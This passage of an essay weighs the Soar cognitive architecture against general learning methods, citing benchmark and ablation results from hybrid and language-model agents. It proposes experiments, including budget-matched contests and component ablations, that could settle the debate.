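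On a standard set of film ratings, the user's next choice was among CogRec's ten recommendations 31.2% of the time. The figure was 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 5.1% for Soar alone. CogRec also beat DeepSeek-V3 by about two percentage points on the other two datasets. Without chunking, CogRec's results fell close to DeepSeek-V3's.

Soar's poor result alone means little, because Hu and colleagues gave it only about 20 hand-written rules and did not let it learn. The comparison between CogRec and DeepSeek-V3 is more informative, but only CogRec could save answers from earlier queries, so its gain may have come from having any memory at all.

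*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing at least three versions of an agent for questions about memory. For CogRec, one version could use Soar's learned rules, one could have no memory, and one could let the language model search a plain text file of earlier answers. If the rules beat the text file when both versions can make the same number of calls to the model, Soar's structure adds something.

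None of these experiments can explain Soar's decline, because a language model, a general learner trained on a vast amount of human text, supplied most of the knowledge. If such a hybrid succeeds, Soar's supporters can credit the architecture and Sutton's can credit the language model. Both sides would have to accept the result if the same model did better with Soar's structure than with a simple memory and loop, and the advantage lasted as the model got stronger.

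Other projects could provide this comparison. *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) describes a large language model that teaches a small one by editing its written knowledge base after each failure. Researchers could copy the finished knowledge base into an agent without the cognitive architecture and measure any loss in performance. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, describe a planned household robot in which Soar checks a language model's answers against its stored information about the room. Little of the integration existed when they wrote, but a later test could compare Soar's checks with the model's checks of its own answers.

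### Cheaper tests

Researchers could start by running Doorenbos's programs for much longer. If Dispatcher kept learning at the same rate, it would have about 11 million rules after solving a hundred times as many problems as in his later experiment. They should use one fixed set of test problems throughout, which would remove the uncertainty in comparing his two experiments. They should also try larger imaginary organisations, because a program may run out of new things to learn about 61 people.

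A neural network could then learn from the same solved problems how to choose operators. If chunking starts to reduce the number of steps again with more practice, that would support the resource explanation. If chunking brings no further reduction but the network keeps improving within the same system of subgoals, Soar's learning method was the problem. The experiment would cover only a narrow task, but it would produce the first scaling curve for Soar's structure with a better learner.

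Someone could also repeat the 2021 NetHack contest with equal budgets. Hand-coded, learned and hybrid entries might each get $1,000, then $10,000, then $100,000 for programming and training, and all could use players' guides. The organisers should measure progress through the game rather than score, since some teams in 2021 raised their scores by staying on the first level. They should also change the properties of monsters and objects, because language models may have been trained on the guides and even the winning program's code. This contest would test how long hand-written domain knowledge stays useful as budgets grow, but it would provide little evidence about Soar's general mechanisms.

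A third test would remove parts from a hybrid that already works. It could follow the design of *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), which tested all 32 combinations of five common parts of a language agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require facts from several articles, a model with 8 billion weights scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. On school mathematics, the same model got 43% right with tools, reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five.

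Testing combinations matters because a part's value can depend on the other parts and on the model. In single runs on the article questions, adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a 70-billion-weight model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the number of parts made almost no difference. Liu mostly tested added instructions, which are much simpler than Soar's mechanisms. Researchers could run a similar test on Soar by switching its subgoals, chunking, operator preferences, factual memory and episodic memory on and off, which again gives 32 combinations, and repeating the test with increasingly strong models.

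Existing studies of single parts suggest that the results would depend heavily on the task. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), removing a simulated household agent's memory of earlier observations cut its success rate from 34.4% to 17.8% on tasks that depended on those observations. In another simulator, the rate fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), removing memory and context had no clear effect for any of three models, whereas the part that controlled the agent's steps generally helped. *AEL* (2026) reports that removing reflection lowered one agent's score from 2.13 to 1.68, but that every extra mechanism the researchers added made it worse. If memory helps only when an agent needs to recall what it saw, an average over many tasks could hide the benefit.

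### The case for investing in new architectures

Mineault and colleagues propose a much larger project. They argue that cognitive architectures could make AI safer because people can inspect and check each module separately. They think such a system could be built with present technology if enough engineers worked on it together.

They would collect large amounts of data on how people behave in many tasks, then train three connected models. The first would predict behaviour. The second would turn a task into a readable program that describes how someone might reason about it. The third would use that program to reach good answers with limited computation. This approach has little in common with Soar's hand-written rules. They also want a new programming language for such models and expect it to be about as hard to develop as PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks.

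Mineault and colleagues agree with Sutton that specifying human-like assumptions by hand doesn't scale, and they would have machines learn most of these assumptions from data. Sutton would probably still object to their reliance on human behaviour, and to people deciding in advance how to divide the system.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) adds that academic groups can't match the compute, data and engineers of AI companies, which are under pressure to scale up what already works. This argument about who should pay is similar to Arthur's about lock-in, and it is a good reason for someone else to fund alternatives. But it would justify funding almost any neglected idea, so it doesn't show that this one deserves more money than others.

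Funders could reasonably begin with the smaller experiments. A few million dollars would pay for the four-system comparison, and Mineault and colleagues' design could serve as the alternative to Soar. If its lead held across a ten-thousandfold range of budgets, the case for the full project would be much stronger.

### What should change people's minds?

If hybrid Soar and the alternative design both fall behind the plain learner, even though their own teams tuned them and had accepted the tasks, supporters of hand-designed architectures should give up the claim that their structure leads to greater ability. They could no longer blame a lack of money. The possibility that a different architecture might have worked would justify testing that architecture, but not assuming it would win.

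If one of these systems keeps or extends its lead at every budget, Sutton's supporters should give up the claim that hand-designed mechanisms of thought always lose. Sutton wrote that general methods win over slightly more time than a typical research project. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, a ten-thousandfold range of budgets covers almost six years. That should be long enough for the lead to start shrinking, even if the curves would cross only at a larger budget.

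They could also say that a successful structure helped learning to scale, as Sutton says of the "fancy algorithms" he accepts. For that to be a prediction, they would have to say before the experiment which of Soar's mechanisms they expect to scale.

People who want modular AI mainly because it is easier to inspect would need a different result to change their minds. They could accept somewhat lower ability for that benefit, so they should say how much lower. They should then test whether inspectors find more faults in the modular system.
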